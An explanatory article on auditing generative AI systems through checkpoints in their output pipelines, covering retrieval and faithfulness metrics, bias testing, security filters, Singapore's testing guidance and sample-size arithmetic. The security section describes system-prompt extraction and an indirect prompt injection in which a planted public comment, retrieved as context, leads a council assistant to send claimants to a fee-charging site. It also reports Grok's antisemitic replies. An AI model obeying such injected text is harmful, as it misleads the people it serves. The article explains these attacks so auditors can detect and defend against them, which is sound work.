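# Auditing generative AI systems through checkpoints on their outputs, without access to model internals

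## What an output pipeline, a checkpoint and black-box access are

A generative AI system produces text, images or other content in response to a request. Most systems that answer in text are built around a large language model (LLM), a program that has learned from a very large body of text to continue whatever text it receives. An audit of a generative AI system is a structured evaluation against stated requirements, such as accurate answers or equal treatment of people from different backgrounds. A few auditors can inspect the model's weights, which are the numbers set by training, and its activations, which are the intermediate values it computes on the way to an answer. The rest work from outside, testing what goes into the system, what comes out and, if the operator lets them, what passes between its parts. This is usually called black-box auditing, though the term covers two quite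 different situations.

### The system around the model

Users almost never deal with a model on its own. The company or public body that runs the service writes standing instructions, adds filters, connects collections of documents and may give the model tools such as web search. The generative AI system consists of the model and everything around it that shapes what the user receives. These surrounding parts can make an answer worse even when the model hasn't changed.

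In March and April 2026, users of Claude Code, a programming assistant from the AI company Anthropic, complained that its answers had become worse. Anthropic's *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports* attributes the problem to three changes. On March 4, the company lowered the default amount of reasoning the model does before answering. From March 26, a bug discarded the model's earlier reasoning at every turn once a session had been idle for more than an hour. On April 16, the company instructed the model to keep final responses to 100 words or fewer unless the task needed more. The API, through which other software calls the models directly, was unaffected, so an auditor testing the models there would have found nothing wrong.

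Grok, the chatbot of Elon Musk's company xAI, posted antisemitic replies on the social network X in July 2025. Engadget's *Grok team apologizes for the chatbot's 'horrific behavior'* (2025) reports that xAI blamed a code update that reactivated obsolete instructions for 16 hours, including one to reply to a post "just like a human". Both accounts come from companies explaining their own failures, but they give specific dates and identify the lines of text at fault.

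Neumann and Singh argue in *Caught in the Cascade* that most audits examine either the model's general abilities or the finished application, and miss the layers in between. They give the example of a hypothetical mental-health chatbot. A user writes "I'm feeling overwhelmed". A memory function adds the user's recent messages about deadlines, a set of therapeutic guidelines then switches to workplace counselling, and a safety filter combines the two and escalates the case as possible burnout. A test of the model would show that it recognises distress, and a test of the application would show the final intervention, but neither would show how a passing remark became a high-priority case. The argument rests on an imagined case rather than a measurement, but the Claude Code and Grok failures both fit it.

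### One request, stage by stage

An output pipeline is the ordered series of stages that data passes through, from the user's request to the final output. Suppose a local council runs an assistant that answers questions about housing benefit, and under the council's rules (invented for this example) anyone with savings below £10,000 may claim. A resident types, "I have £9,000 in savings. Can I still get housing benefit?"

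An input filter scans the message for abuse and for personal data such as bank card numbers, finds none and lets it through. The software then adds the system prompt, the standing instructions that the model receives before anything the user writes. Here they tell the model to answer only from official documents and to name the page it relied on. *Configuration, Not Conscience* (2026), a study of 407 leaked and reconstructed system prompts, notes that operators rarely publish them. A search component then compares the question with an index of the council's documents and retrieves the passages closest to it in meaning. The software combines the instructions, question and passages into a single input and sends it to the model, which writes a draft. This arrangement is commonly called retrieval-augmented generation, or RAG. An output filter checks the draft and either releases it or replaces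 it with a refusal, and the result appears on the resident's screen.

An auditor could place a checkpoint at any of these stages.

| Stage | What a checkpoint could capture | A possible criterion | A possible checker |
|---|---|---|---|
| Input filter | The resident's message and the filter's decision | No message containing a card number gets through | Rule |
| System prompt | The full instructions sent with this request | The text matches the version the council approved | Rule |
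| Retrieval | The passages returned, with source and date | At least one passage states the savings limit | LLM judge |
| Model call | The draft answer | Every figure in the draft appears in a retrieved passage | Rule or LLM judge |
| Output filter | The draft and the filter's decision on it | The filter releases acceptable drafts and stops the others | Person |
| Answer | The text on the resident's screen | The answer agrees with the council's rules | Person |

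Real services such as GOV.UK Chat, the British government's chatbot for official guidance, work much like this. The Department for Science, Innovation and Technology (DSIT) describes the system in a public transparency record, *GOV.UK Chat*. As of October 2025, the system rejected any question in which simple text patterns matched a phone number, email address or card number. A model then classified the question and chose a response strategy. The system searched roughly 100,000 pages, cut into some 700,000 passages, and another LLM checked each draft for tone, quality and unwanted advice before release. The operator kept each question, its answer and the individual model responses for 12 months. A stored record of what every stage received and produced for one request is called a trace, and most checkpoint audits work from traces.

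### Place, criterion and checker

A checkpoint is a point in the output pipeline where someone captures data and tests it against a stated criterion. To define one takes a place, a criterion and a checker, meaning whatever applies the criterion: a rule, a statistical measure, a classifier (a model trained to sort items into categories), an LLM judge or a person. An LLM judge is a language model with instructions to grade another system's output. In the housing example, one checkpoint might sit between retrieval and the model call, require that at least one passage state the savings limit, and leave the decision to an LLM judge. At the same place, a simple rule could test whether every passage comes from the current edition of the guidance. That would be a different checkpoint, with different blind spots. (In machine learning the word also means a saved copy of a model partway through training,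 which has nothing to do with auditors' checkpoints.)

Commercial platforms sell something close to this. Microsoft's Foundry, a platform for building AI applications, offers controls that each specify a risk to detect, an intervention point at which to scan for it, and an action to take. For a plain model, the intervention points are the user's input and the final output. For agents, in which a model chooses and calls tools, a preview version adds the tool call and the content the tool returns.

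A checkpoint that only records its findings serves an audit, while one that also blocks or alters the data is a guardrail. The same check can often do either job. For example, Microsoft's groundedness check, which looks for statements that the source material does not support, can either mark where the unsupported passage begins and ends or block the text. AWS's *Options for handling harmful content detected by Amazon Bedrock Guardrails* describes a "detect" mode for Amazon's cloud service, in which a filter records in the trace that it found, say, violent content, but lets the text pass. Operators use this mode to find out how often a filter would block harmless text before customers run into the problem. AWS's *Use the InvokeGuardrailChecks API in your application* describes another interface, which never blocks text but returns a score between 0 and 1 that the developer can use to decide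 what to do.

Guardrails complicate an audit because they change the output that later stages receive. If the housing assistant's model wrongly writes that the savings limit is £1,000 and the output filter stops the draft, the resident sees only a polite refusal. An auditor reading only final answers would count a refusal and miss the model's error. An auditor who also read the drafts would find the error and want to know how many similar ones the filter lets through.

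### What the auditor can reach

How much of this an auditor can do depends on access, which comes in three levels. With query-only access, the auditor can only send inputs and read final outputs. With pipeline access, the auditor can also read what passes between the stages. White-box access adds the model's weights and activations.

*AI Forensics Across White-, Grey-, and Black-Box Access* (Dehghantanha and Homayoun, 2026) illustrates the levels of access with an invented incident. A financial firm's assistant, built on another company's model, starts steering clients toward a fraudulent product. The firm can compare logs, prompts, retrieved documents and records of tool calls, and can rerun the parts it controls, which may expose a corrupted document or a planted instruction. It cannot inspect the model, but the model's developer can do so and can also test whether someone tampered with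 the training data. An outside regulator has only the harmful answers and must infer the cause from further queries, with much less confidence. Dehghantanha and Homayoun consider the firm's position the most common in practice, though they give no figures.

They use the term "grey-box" for the firm's position, but other papers use it differently. In *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits* (2024), Casper, Ezell and colleagues use it for a partial view inside the model, such as some of its activations or the probabilities it assigns to possible next words. *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026) uses the term similarly and adds the model's written-out reasoning. An auditor with "grey-box access" might therefore have every log in the pipeline but no probabilities, or the reverse. Casper and colleagues also describe "outside-the-box" access to code, documentation and internal test results.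 An auditor can have this with any level of access to the model, and it supplies a different kind of evidence. *Actionable Meta-Requirements for AI Robustness Auditing* (2026) likewise treats test results as only one type of audit evidence, alongside logs, documentation and development records.

"Without access to model internals" therefore covers both query-only and pipeline access, and most checkpoints need pipeline access. A query-only auditor can fill in only the last of the table's six rows and part of the first. Casper and colleagues also point out that an outsider cannot study an input or output filter separately from the rest of the system. Yet outsiders seldom get more than query access. *Frontier AI Auditing* describes third-party access to the most advanced systems as often limited to queries and dependent on the developer's discretion, and *Towards Auditing AI Systems in the Wild*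 (2026) likewise associates external researchers with queries and internal teams with full access. Researchers dispute whether queries alone can support a rigorous audit. The results also depend on which system the auditor queries. An auditor of the housing assistant who gets API access to the underlying model is testing it without the council's instructions, documents or filters.

### Testing the whole and testing the parts

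The *Starter Kit for Testing LLM-Based Applications for Safety and Reliability* (2026) is voluntary guidance from Singapore's Infocomm Media Development Authority (IMDA), based in part on a pilot with more than 30 companies. It distinguishes output testing from component testing. Output testing treats the application as a black box and evaluates only its final outputs. Component testing examines parts of the pipeline, either by testing a part in isolation or by removing it and observing what changes. Anthropic's engineers found their faulty instruction by removal, deleting lines from the system prompt and running a broader set of evaluations, one of which showed a 3% drop. The instruction had previously passed several weeks of internal testing.

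Component testing is useful even when the final answers look fine. Suppose that, for the resident with £9,000, the search component returns only passages about council tax, none of which mentions the savings limit for housing benefit. The model answers from its training data that the limit is £10,000 and the resident may claim. The answer is correct, so it passes any output test. A year later the council lowers the limit to £8,000 and adds the new page to the index. The search misses that page too, the model repeats the old figure, and a resident who is no longer eligible fills in a claim. A checkpoint on the retrieved passages would have exposed the search fault before it led to a wrong answer.

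Such masking is common, at least on questions of general knowledge. In *Sufficient Context* (2024), models correctly answered between 35% and 62% of the questions for which an automated rater judged the retrieved text insufficient. The paper attributes most of this to what the models had learned in training. In *RARE* (2026), retrieval raised accuracy on general questions drawn from Wikipedia by only about 7 percentage points. A correct answer to such a question is therefore weak evidence that retrieval worked. Models have probably learned less about a rule that a single council publishes, so masking should be less common there, but an auditor would have to measure it.

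Wrong answers are also ambiguous. *A Systems-Level Analysis of Sensitivity, Robustness, and Stability in Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (2026) separates three causes: the search never found the right source, the software left out the decisive passage when it assembled the model's input, or the model had the passage and still answered wrongly. Each needs a different fix, and a single accuracy figure doesn't show which one occurred. Testing the parts separately is not enough either. The same study found that better retrieval did not reliably improve answers, possibly because extra passages make the model's task harder. *RAG-TESTER* (2026) notes that retrieval scores do not directly measure whether the model uses the evidence correctly. The builders of GOV.UK Chat assessed both the individual components and the whole system, according to the Government Digital Service's *Developing GOV.UK Chat*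 (2026).

### Errors, bias and security weaknesses

The IMDA guidance lists five risks: inaccuracy, bias in decisions, undesirable content, leaks of sensitive data and vulnerability to adversarial prompts, which are inputs written to defeat the system's safeguards. An auditor can group these into errors, bias and security weaknesses. Undesirable content counts as a security weakness if someone set out to provoke it, and as an error otherwise.

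The housing assistant would make an error if it told the resident with £9,000 in savings that they had too much to claim. Bias is harder to see, because each answer may look reasonable by itself. If two residents send the same question under different names, and the assistant invites one to apply but first asks the other about immigration status, an auditor can see the difference only by comparing the two answers.

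Security weaknesses involve someone who wants the system to fail. An attacker might try to extract the system prompt, and *Eight in Ten LLMs Leak System-Prompt Secrets* (2026) advises operators to assume that no part of the prompt will stay private, however firmly they instruct the model to protect it. An attacker might also target the system without ever talking to the assistant. Suppose the council's index includes public comments on a consultation page, and one comment contains an instruction to send all claimants to a website that charges a fee. When a resident asks an ordinary question, retrieval returns the comment and the model follows the instruction. This is an indirect prompt injection. The resident sees one odd link, whereas a checkpoint on the retrieved passages would capture the attacker's words before the model received them.

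## How checkpoints are designed for errors, bias and security

An auditor designing a checkpoint decides where to capture data, which property to test, what to compare the data with, which checker to use, which test data to send through the system, what threshold to set, and whether to record failures or block them. These choices depend on one another. For example, an auditor who captures only final answers cannot use a checker that needs the retrieved passages.

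### From a complaint to a checkpoint

Suppose residents complain that the council's housing assistant gave them application deadlines that don't exist. An auditor who captures only final answers can confirm that a deadline is wrong, but can't tell whether it came from an old document or from the model. The auditor can tell which by also capturing the retrieved passages and the draft answer.

*A Reference Architecture for Designing Foundation Model Based Systems* (Lu, Zhu and colleagues, 2024; first posted in 2023), an early plan from Australia's national science agency, CSIRO, puts guardrails at three stages. Before the model runs, guardrails reject requests outside the system's scope or remove personal data. While it runs, they monitor its reasoning, the retrieved data, the tools it calls and the output of each step. Afterwards, they test the result. A "verifier", which may be a person or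 another model, does the checking, and a log keeps the inputs and outputs of every component along with the prompt version. The researchers evaluated the plan by mapping it onto one chatbot of their own, which shows that the parts fit a real system but not that the guardrails catch anything. They also expected models to absorb many of the surrounding components over time, which would leave auditors with fewer places to check.

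After choosing where to put a checkpoint, the auditor needs a property that two people would judge the same way. "The answer is accurate" is too loose. "Every deadline in the draft appears in a retrieved passage" is much better, though it is narrower than accuracy, because a draft with the wrong deadline will pass if the passage is out of date.

The property largely determines what the auditor compares the output with. There are five common options.

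| Compared with | Example | What the comparison can miss |
|---|---|---|
| Ground truth, meaning an answer known to be correct | The savings limit in the answer against the £10,000 in the council's rules | Errors on questions for which nobody has prepared an answer |
| A source document | The deadline in the draft against the retrieved passages | Errors in the document |
| A repeated run | The same question sent ten times | A mistake the system makes every time |
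| An altered twin input | The same question under two different names | Treatment that is equally bad for both |
| A written rule | No answer may contain a bank card number | Anything the rule's author did not foresee |

The natural choice is to check the deadlines against the source document, using an LLM judge or a rule that matches dates. The test data should resemble what residents send. IMDA, the Singaporean authority behind the Starter Kit, recommends including both common questions and those where a mistake would be costly, with wording, spelling and language as varied as real users' own. When the testing company Resaro examined an assistant that summarises money-laundering alerts, it used 200 samples in English, 100 in Mandarin and 100 with realistic faults such as missing values. IMDA suggests a minimum of 30 to 50 prompts for a narrow topic and 100 to 200 for a wider one, although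 samples of that size can easily miss rare failures.

The threshold is the score the system needs to pass. IMDA advises organisations to set it before testing so they can't adjust it to suit the results. Where a failure would be illegal or cause severe harm, it recommends a "hard gate" of zero failures in the test set. In other cases, the threshold can be that the new system does at least as well as its previous version or the staff who used to do the work. Litmus, a testing service for Singapore's government agencies, requires 95% safe responses by default, but a single failure on a high-stakes matter calls for investigation whatever the overall score. An invented deadline could cost a resident several weeks' benefit, so the council might reasonably use a hard gate, although passing it would show only that the assistant had handled the cases in the test set.

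The last choice is whether the checkpoint should record suspect answers or block them. If it blocks a correct answer, the resident has to phone the council, which is probably less bad than missing out on benefit because of a false deadline. That favours blocking, though only after a trial in recording mode.

### Kinds of checker

Rules take little compute and give the same result every time. They work well for card numbers, multiple-choice answers and anything else with a fixed form, but they are rigid. A rule that looks for "£10,000" will miss "ten thousand pounds".

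Statistical measures allow an output to differ somewhat from a reference answer. The simplest count how many words, or short runs of words, the two share. They give low scores to good paraphrases and can give high scores to serious mistakes. For example, "you may claim" and "you may not claim" differ by only one word. Other measures use a language model to compare meanings. These treat "a cat on the sofa" and "a feline on the couch" as close matches, but they need more computation and their scores are harder to interpret.

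Off-the-shelf classifiers are easy to connect and fairly consistent, and many give a score as well as a category. However, their categories are fixed and may not match the auditor's. A classifier trained to detect hate speech won't flag unauthorised legal advice from the housing assistant.

LLM judges are much more flexible because the auditor can write the criterion in ordinary language. IMDA warns that their verdicts can change from one run to the next, that they tend to score longer outputs higher, and that they may share the weaknesses they are supposed to detect. Further training on a single task makes a judge more consistent but requires suitable examples and may make it less useful for other tasks.

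Human reviewers can apply specialist knowledge and notice sarcasm or coded insults that automated checkers miss, but they are slow and expensive, and they disagree with one another on subjective matters. IMDA therefore recommends using automated checkers to handle large volumes and having experts review a sample of the verdicts, starting with borderline cases. Singapore's legal academy combined several methods for GPT-Legal, a tool that summarises court judgments. The tool's developers measured word overlap to see whether summaries used the proper legal terms, checked each sentence's meaning against the judgment, and then had people look for subtler errors.

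A checker can miss a real failure or flag an acceptable output. Its sensitivity is the share of real failures it flags, and its specificity is the share of acceptable outputs it passes. The false-alarm rate is one minus the specificity. Which checker is better depends on which mistake matters more. Project Moonshot, an open-source testing toolkit, pairs a benchmark of harmful requests with the classifier Llama Guard 2 because the classifier missed fewer unacceptable responses than the alternatives the toolkit's developers considered.

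### Errors: testing retrieval and generation separately

To test the search on its own, an auditor with pipeline access needs a set of questions, the passages that the search returned for each, and the passages that it should have returned. Two measures then follow:

Retrieval precision = relevant passages retrieved ÷ all passages retrieved

Retrieval recall = relevant passages retrieved ÷ all relevant passages in the index

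Suppose the council's index contains four passages relevant to a question about savings. The search returns five passages, including three of the four relevant ones. Precision is 3/5, or 0.60, and recall is 3/4, or 0.75. Neither figure measures how much the missing passage matters. If that passage contains a special rule for pensioners, the assistant may mislead every pensioner who asks.

A simple rule can calculate both measures by comparing document identifiers. Ragas' *Context Precision*, part of the documentation for an open-source evaluation library, describes precision calculated this way. The OECD's *Catalogue of Tools & Metrics for Trustworthy AI* uses the same term for a measure that gives more credit when relevant passages appear near the top of the results. A common method is to average the precision at each position where a relevant passage appears. If three of five retrieved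 passages are relevant, the score is 1 when they come first and about 0.48 (the average of 1/3, 2/4 and 3/5) when they come last. Plain precision is 0.60 in both cases, so a report that gives "context precision" without a formula is hard to interpret.

The hard part is establishing which passages the search should have returned. One shortcut is to take a passage from the index, have a model write a question that the passage answers, and treat that passage as the correct result. IMDA points out that this fails when documents overlap. If two pages state the savings limit and the search returns the one the question was not written from, the test records a failure even though the result was correct. Without ground truth, an LLM judge can rate the relevance of each retrieved passage. These ratings measure precision but not recall, because they do not cover relevant passages that the search missed.

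This is a serious gap, since IMDA suggests putting recall first. Models are usually good at ignoring irrelevant passages, but they can't use a passage they never received. If recall is high and the answers are still poor, the search may be returning too much irrelevant text.

To test the generated answer, the auditor breaks it into separate claims and compares them with an expected answer. Precision is the share of the generated answer's claims that are correct. Completeness is the number of correct claims divided by the number of claims in the expected answer. If the assistant makes three claims, all correct, and the expected answer contains four, precision is 1 and completeness is 0.75. The right balance between precision and completeness depends on the system. An incomplete answer may do little harm in a chat, where the resident can ask a follow-up question, but a clause missing from a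 contract review could be an important one.

Comparing retrieval and answer scores can reveal the fault described earlier, in which the housing assistant gave the right savings limit without finding the page that states it. According to *AutoRAG evaluation metrics*, documentation from the software company Red Hat, the signs are correct answers combined with poor retrieval or with little support in the retrieved documents.

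An auditor can also provoke this fault. KnowOrNot, a tool from Singapore's government technology agency, removes information one piece at a time and tests whether the model still answers. If the council's auditor removed every passage on the savings limit, the assistant should reply "I don't know". If it still replied "£10,000", the figure would have come from outside the documents.

### Two meanings of "faithfulness"

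Agreement between an answer and its sources is usually called "faithfulness", but evaluation tools define it in two ways. Ragas counts a claim only if the retrieved text supports it (Ragas documentation, *Faithfulness*), while DeepEval counts any claim that the retrieved text does not contradict (DeepEval documentation, *Faithfulness*). Both divide the number of counted claims by the total number of claims.

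The choice of definition matters because residents complained about invented deadlines. Suppose the only retrieved passage reads, "Residents with savings below £10,000 may claim housing benefit." The assistant tells a resident with £9,000, "You may claim. The savings limit is £10,000. You must apply by 31 March." The passage supports the first two claims but doesn't mention a deadline. The answer scores 2/3, or 0.67, under the stricter definition, but 1 under the looser one, because nothing in the passage rules out a deadline of 31 March. If the council requires every claim to be faithful, the answer fails under the stricter definition but passes under the looser one.

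Auditors can easily choose the wrong definition by accident. According to DeepEval's FAQ, a true claim absent from the retrieved text counts as unfaithful, which contradicts the tool's own method. An optional setting withholds credit from ambiguous claims, but it is off by default. DeepEvalEx's *Faithfulness Metric*, which documents a third-party version of the tool, states explicitly that claims the source doesn't mention count as faithful. DeepEval also offers a mode in which a different model, Jev, judges support and contradiction separately and gives support twice the weight. Two auditors could therefore use the same tool and metric but measure different things.

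Official guidance does not remove the confusion. The OECD catalogue uses the stricter definition. So does IMDA, which calls an answer grounded if a source supports every claim, yet it lists DeepEval's metric among the tools for measuring this. The looser definition can suit a general assistant, which may add harmless common knowledge that no document contains and would be penalised for it under the stricter test. An auditor can find out which definition a tool applies by giving it one claim that the source neither supports nor contradicts.

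The pass mark needs attention too. DeepEval's default is 0.5, so even with the stricter definition the answer with the invented deadline would pass.

### Bias: comparing groups and altering individual cases

Parity testing compares a system's results across groups. Suppose a recruitment tool recommends 42% of men and 30% of women for interview. The impact ratio is the lower selection rate divided by the higher one:

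Impact ratio = 30% ÷ 42% = 0.71

Under the US Equal Employment Opportunity Commission's four-fifths rule, a ratio below 0.80 is a possible sign of bias and calls for further investigation. Such a ratio does not establish discrimination, because it does not account for who was qualified.

For example, suppose 100 men and 100 women applied. Of the men, 50 were qualified, and the tool recommended 40 of these and two others. Of the women, 35 were qualified, and it recommended 28 of these and two others. The selection rates are 42% and 30%, but qualified men and qualified women had the same 80% chance of a recommendation, which IMDA calls true positive rate parity. This result would satisfy an auditor who cares most about overlooked talent, but not one who wants both groups to receive a similar share of interviews. To recommend 42 women, the tool would have to include at least seven who weren't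 qualified. Some definitions of fairness conflict whenever groups differ in how many members qualify, so the auditor has to choose a definition and justify it.

Equal rates can also hide problems. A tool could recommend 40% of each group but choose the best men and a random selection of women. To detect that, the auditor needs labels showing who was qualified, and those labels may be unfair. If they come from past managers who underrated women, a tool that copies the managers' decisions will look accurate. Parity testing also needs many cases in every group, both successful and unsuccessful.

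Perturbation testing avoids the need for such labels. The auditor takes a real or realistic input, changes a detail that should make no difference, and sees whether the decision changes. If the auditor submits 200 CVs to the recruitment tool, changes only the applicant's gender in each and submits them again, and 14 decisions change, the flip rate is:

Flip rate = 14 ÷ 200 = 7%

The 7% figure does not show which way the decisions changed. All 14 changes might favour men, or seven might favour men and seven women. A generative system can also give different answers to identical inputs, so the auditor should submit unaltered CVs twice. If 5% of decisions change even then, most of the 7% may be noise.

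A low flip rate is evidence only about the detail the auditor changed. Changing "female" to "male" leaves other clues to gender in place, such as maternity leave. In Singapore, completed National Service suggests an applicant is a male citizen. IMDA therefore recommends altering indirect clues as well, and testing combinations such as gender with caring responsibilities. Even then, perturbation testing can miss a rule that is the same for everyone but affects groups differently. If the recruitment tool marks down any career break, changing the gender on a CV does not change the result, even though women may be marked down far more often. Parity testing could detect that difference.

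The two approaches can also work together. In a pilot in Singapore, the assurance company Asenion tested an interview-scoring tool from the Taiwanese start-up Mind Interview. It created fictional candidates who differed in gender and race but gave identical answers, then compared the groups' scores using the four-fifths rule. Because the answers were identical, differences in qualifications could not explain a gap in scores. However, the test can't show how the tool scores the varied answers that real candidates give.

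Both methods need a clear decision to compare, but the housing assistant writes only text, so the auditor would have to reduce each answer to something countable, such as whether it invites the resident to apply. That can hide bias in the wording. For example, a recruitment tool might recommend a candidate both before and after the auditor changes the candidate's gender, but in one version explain that women are naturally suited to the role. A rule that compares only the recommendations would record no change, so the auditor would need an LLM judge or a person to read the explanations.

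The same tests can help locate the source of a disparity. If an input filter is supposed to remove gender from CVs, the auditor can send it unedited CVs and inspect its output. The whole system still needs testing afterwards, because the filter may delete the word "female" but keep a mention of maternity leave, which also indicates gender.

### Security: misses and wrongful refusals

Security checkpoints look for different things at different places. For the housing assistant, they might work as follows.

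| Place | What the check looks for | A miss | A wrongful refusal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Input | Attempts to override the system's instructions, unnecessary personal data | A hostile message reaches the model | The filter stops a resident who quotes a landlord's threat |
| Retrieved text | Instructions aimed at the model, documents the user has no right to see | The model obeys a stranger's comment | The check removes official guidance because it tells claimants what to do |
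| Output | Private data, confidential instructions, harmful content | Another claimant's address appears on screen | The filter deletes the council's own phone number |
| Tool call | A forbidden tool, invalid details, an action the user didn't request | The assistant emails a claimant's file to an outsider | The assistant can't send a form that the resident asked for |

Checkpoints have to review tool calls before they run, because a later check could detect that an email had been sent but could not stop it. Anthropic's *Demystifying evals for AI agents* explains that agents are harder to evaluate because they call tools, change the state of their environment and adapt to intermediate results over many turns. An auditor who looks only at the final message may see a confirmation without learning which actions led to it.

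A filter that refuses every message is useless, but it would look perfect if a test measured only missed attacks. Suppose the council tests its input filter with 100 hostile messages and 1,000 ordinary ones. The filter gives each message a risk score from 0 to 1 and blocks anything above a threshold. At a threshold of 0.8, it stops 80 of the hostile messages and wrongly refuses 10 of the ordinary ones. At 0.5, it stops 95 but refuses 60. If the assistant receives 10,000 messages a week and ten are hostile, the lower threshold would stop one or two more attacks a week but also wrongly refuse about 500 more ordinary messages. To decide whether that is worthwhile, the council needs to know both error rates and what an attack could achieve.

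To measure wrongful refusals, an auditor needs harmless requests that look suspicious, such as one asking how to make one's wife explode with laughter. XSTest, a public benchmark, has 250 such requests and 200 that are unsafe. But public benchmarks like this can mislead an auditor of a specialised system. The housing assistant, for example, should probably decline to write jokes, so it would be a mistake to count that refusal as wrongful.

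When a filter fails, its scores help explain why. If a hostile message scored 0.7 against a threshold of 0.8, the filter detected the risk and a lower threshold might be enough. If it scored 0.02, no sensible threshold would catch it, and the operator needs an additional filter. IMDA advises testers to take these scores from the logs or, if nobody kept them, to run the failed messages through the filter again.

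To test for leaks, an auditor can place unique marker phrases in the documents and check whether they ever appear in an answer to someone who shouldn't see them. A rule can detect these phrases reliably. But a system may also agree to reveal a claimant's address and then give a false one. Its safeguards have then failed even though no data has leaked, so IMDA suggests measuring how often the system tries to comply as well as how often it discloses something. Safeguards that work in English can also fail in Chinese, as the security testing firm Vulcan found in one company's internal chatbot.

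Testing how well the system does its ordinary work with and without an attack is also useful, because an attack can do damage even if the attacker never gets what they want. For example, the housing assistant might answer 90% of questions correctly in normal conditions but only 60% when the retrieved text contains hostile instructions. If it answers 60% correctly in both conditions, something other than the attack is causing the errors.

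### The procedure in Singapore's Starter Kit

The Starter Kit brings most of these methods into one procedure. IMDA published version 1.0 in January 2026, after a public consultation that drew feedback from more than 60 companies. The procedure mainly covers testing before release and has three steps.

First, the organisation considers how people will use the system, then identifies the risks that matter, decides how much testing they justify and sets thresholds. A medical chatbot that summarises patients' histories might leave out a condition or invent one. If it also advises on how urgently patients need care, it might systematically recommend less care for some groups. A system that acts without human review, or produces more text than anyone can check, needs more testing.

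Second, the organisation tests the final outputs and then the components, either by testing a component alone or by removing it from the system. For example, a tester can test a filter alone by sending it messages whose correct classification is known.

The Starter Kit applies the removal method to system prompts. Suppose 100 attempts to obtain private data from the housing assistant succeed 12 times without its system prompt and nine times with it. The prompt helps only a little, and the operator might add the types of data it omits. If the prompt made leaks more common, it would need a complete redesign. If leaks stopped but the assistant also refused ordinary questions, the prompt would be too strict. Removing a component can reveal interactions that testing one component alone would miss. However, the results can be hard to interpret, because the rest of the system may depend on the missing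 part. For example, an assistant allowed to answer only from documents should refuse every question when retrieval is removed, so the test reveals little about the quality of the search.

In the third step, the organisation compares the results with its thresholds and examines the failures. A system with 99% accuracy may pass even if the remaining 1% of its answers are dangerous. IMDA recommends breaking results down by topic, demographic group or type of attack, and repeating tests to see how much the scores vary. It also recommends reading the failed cases, because errors by the LLM judge sometimes cause a very poor score. The organisation may change a threshold after seeing the results, but only with evidence and a written record. It should test again after any significant change to the system, including its model or system prompt, because fixing one problem can create another.

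The ready-made tests are less complete than the guidance. The AI Verify Foundation's *Starter Kit Cookbooks* lists those available in Moonshot, which the foundation develops. They include 17,487 general-knowledge questions, 276 on facts about Singapore and 251 prompts that test resistance to attack. None covers bias, which IMDA considers too dependent on context for a standard benchmark. The only test for disclosure of sensitive data consists of 100 privacy prompts, and IMDA notes that such prompts do not directly test for leaks. The council would therefore have to write its own tests to find out whether its assistant reveals claimants' addresses, even if it ran every test in the collection.

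The Starter Kit draws on practitioners' experience, not on experiments showing that systems tested this way fail less often, but it is becoming influential. Singapore has proposed an international standard for testing generative AI, ISO/IEC 42119-8, that builds on the kit, according to Enterprise Singapore's *Singapore champions new global AI testing standardisation efforts* (April 2026). Version 1.0 of the kit leaves testing agents to future work. Singapore has a separate framework for deploying agents responsibly, which gained case studies from organisations in May 2026, according to the AI Verify Foundation's *Resource Library*.

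## What the mathematics says about counting and missing failures

The result of an audit is often a count, such as three wrong answers out of 300. Its reliability depends on how many cases the auditor tested, whether those cases resemble real use, how often the checker is wrong, and whether the fault appears at all in the data the checker reads. Basic probability is enough to address most of these questions. Results from cryptography establish the limits on detecting faults that someone has hidden on purpose.

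### How many clean tests it takes

Suppose the housing assistant answers a share p of residents' questions wrongly, and an auditor tests it on n questions picked at random from those that residents send. Each answer is right with probability 1 − p. If the tests are independent, all n answers are right with probability (1 − p)ⁿ, so:

Chance of seeing at least one failure = 1 − (1 − p)ⁿ

With a failure rate of 1% and 300 questions, the chance of seeing no failures, (1 − p)ⁿ, is about 0.049, so the auditor has a 95% chance of seeing at least one. If all 300 answers are right, the auditor can exclude failure rates above about 1% at 95% confidence, because a system with a higher rate would get every answer right less than 5% of the time. The test does not exclude a rate of 0.9%, which would mean 90 wrong answers a week for an assistant that receives 10,000 questions a week.

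Solving for n gives the number of tests needed to see at least one failure with a chosen probability C:

n = ln(1 − C) ÷ ln(1 − p)

Here ln is the natural logarithm. At 95%, the answer is close to 3 ÷ p.

| True failure rate | Tests for a 95% chance of seeing a failure | Tests for a 99.99% chance |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 299 | 917 |
| 0.1% | 2,995 | 9,206 |
| 0.01% | 29,956 | 92,099 |

Srivastava (2026), in *Fundamental Limits of Black-Box Safety Evaluation*, uses an approximate form of this formula and gets 2,996 tests for a 0.1% failure rate at 95% confidence. The theorem states that this many tests are required, but the proof shows only that they are enough.

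A widely available figure is much further off. In the AI Verify Foundation's report on Singapore's testing pilot, Safeer Mohiuddin, co-founder of the testing company Guardrails AI, writes that catching a failure that occurs 0.01% of the time with 99.99% confidence takes about 10,000 prompts per risk category. IMDA repeats the claim in a footnote to the Starter Kit. But 10,000 prompts give only a 63% chance of seeing the failure (1 − 0.9999¹⁰⁰⁰⁰ ≈ 0.63). Reaching 99.99% takes about 92,100 prompts, roughly nine times as many. The mistake may come from treating the average wait for such a failure, which is 10,000 prompts, as enough to be nearly certain of seeing it. Mohiuddin and IMDA both use the figure to argue that brute-force testing is impractical, and the correct number strengthens their argument.

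Most testers in the pilot used a few hundred cases, though two used tens of thousands or more. A few hundred clean results can exclude a failure rate of 1% or so. The minimum samples that IMDA suggests are smaller: 50 clean answers on a narrow topic cannot exclude failure rates up to 5.8%, and 200 on a wider topic cannot exclude rates up to 1.5%. Splitting a sample across risks also weakens it. If the council spreads 300 prompts evenly over five risks, a clean result on any one risk excludes only rates above 4.9%.

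One failure in 300 tests raises the upper limit on the failure rate from 1.0%, the limit with no failures, to about 1.6%. A requirement of zero failures can therefore pass one system and reject another when the data barely distinguish them, though the requirement may still be right if the failure is serious enough. An operator can also meet it by repeating the tests. A system with a 1% failure rate has a 4.9% chance of passing a fresh set of 300 tests without a failure, and about a 40% chance of doing so at least once in ten attempts. An auditor who receives only the clean run needs to know how many other runs there were.

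### When the tests don't resemble real use

All these figures assume that the auditor picks test questions at random from real ones. Suppose one in five questions from residents concerns a pensioner, and the assistant gets all of those wrong and everything else right, so its failure rate is 20%. Suppose also that council staff wrote the test questions, and only one in 5,000 of the questions they think of concerns a pensioner. A set of 300 then has a 94% chance of containing no questions about pensioners. If it contains none, the auditor will see 300 right answers and conclude that the failure rate is below 1%.

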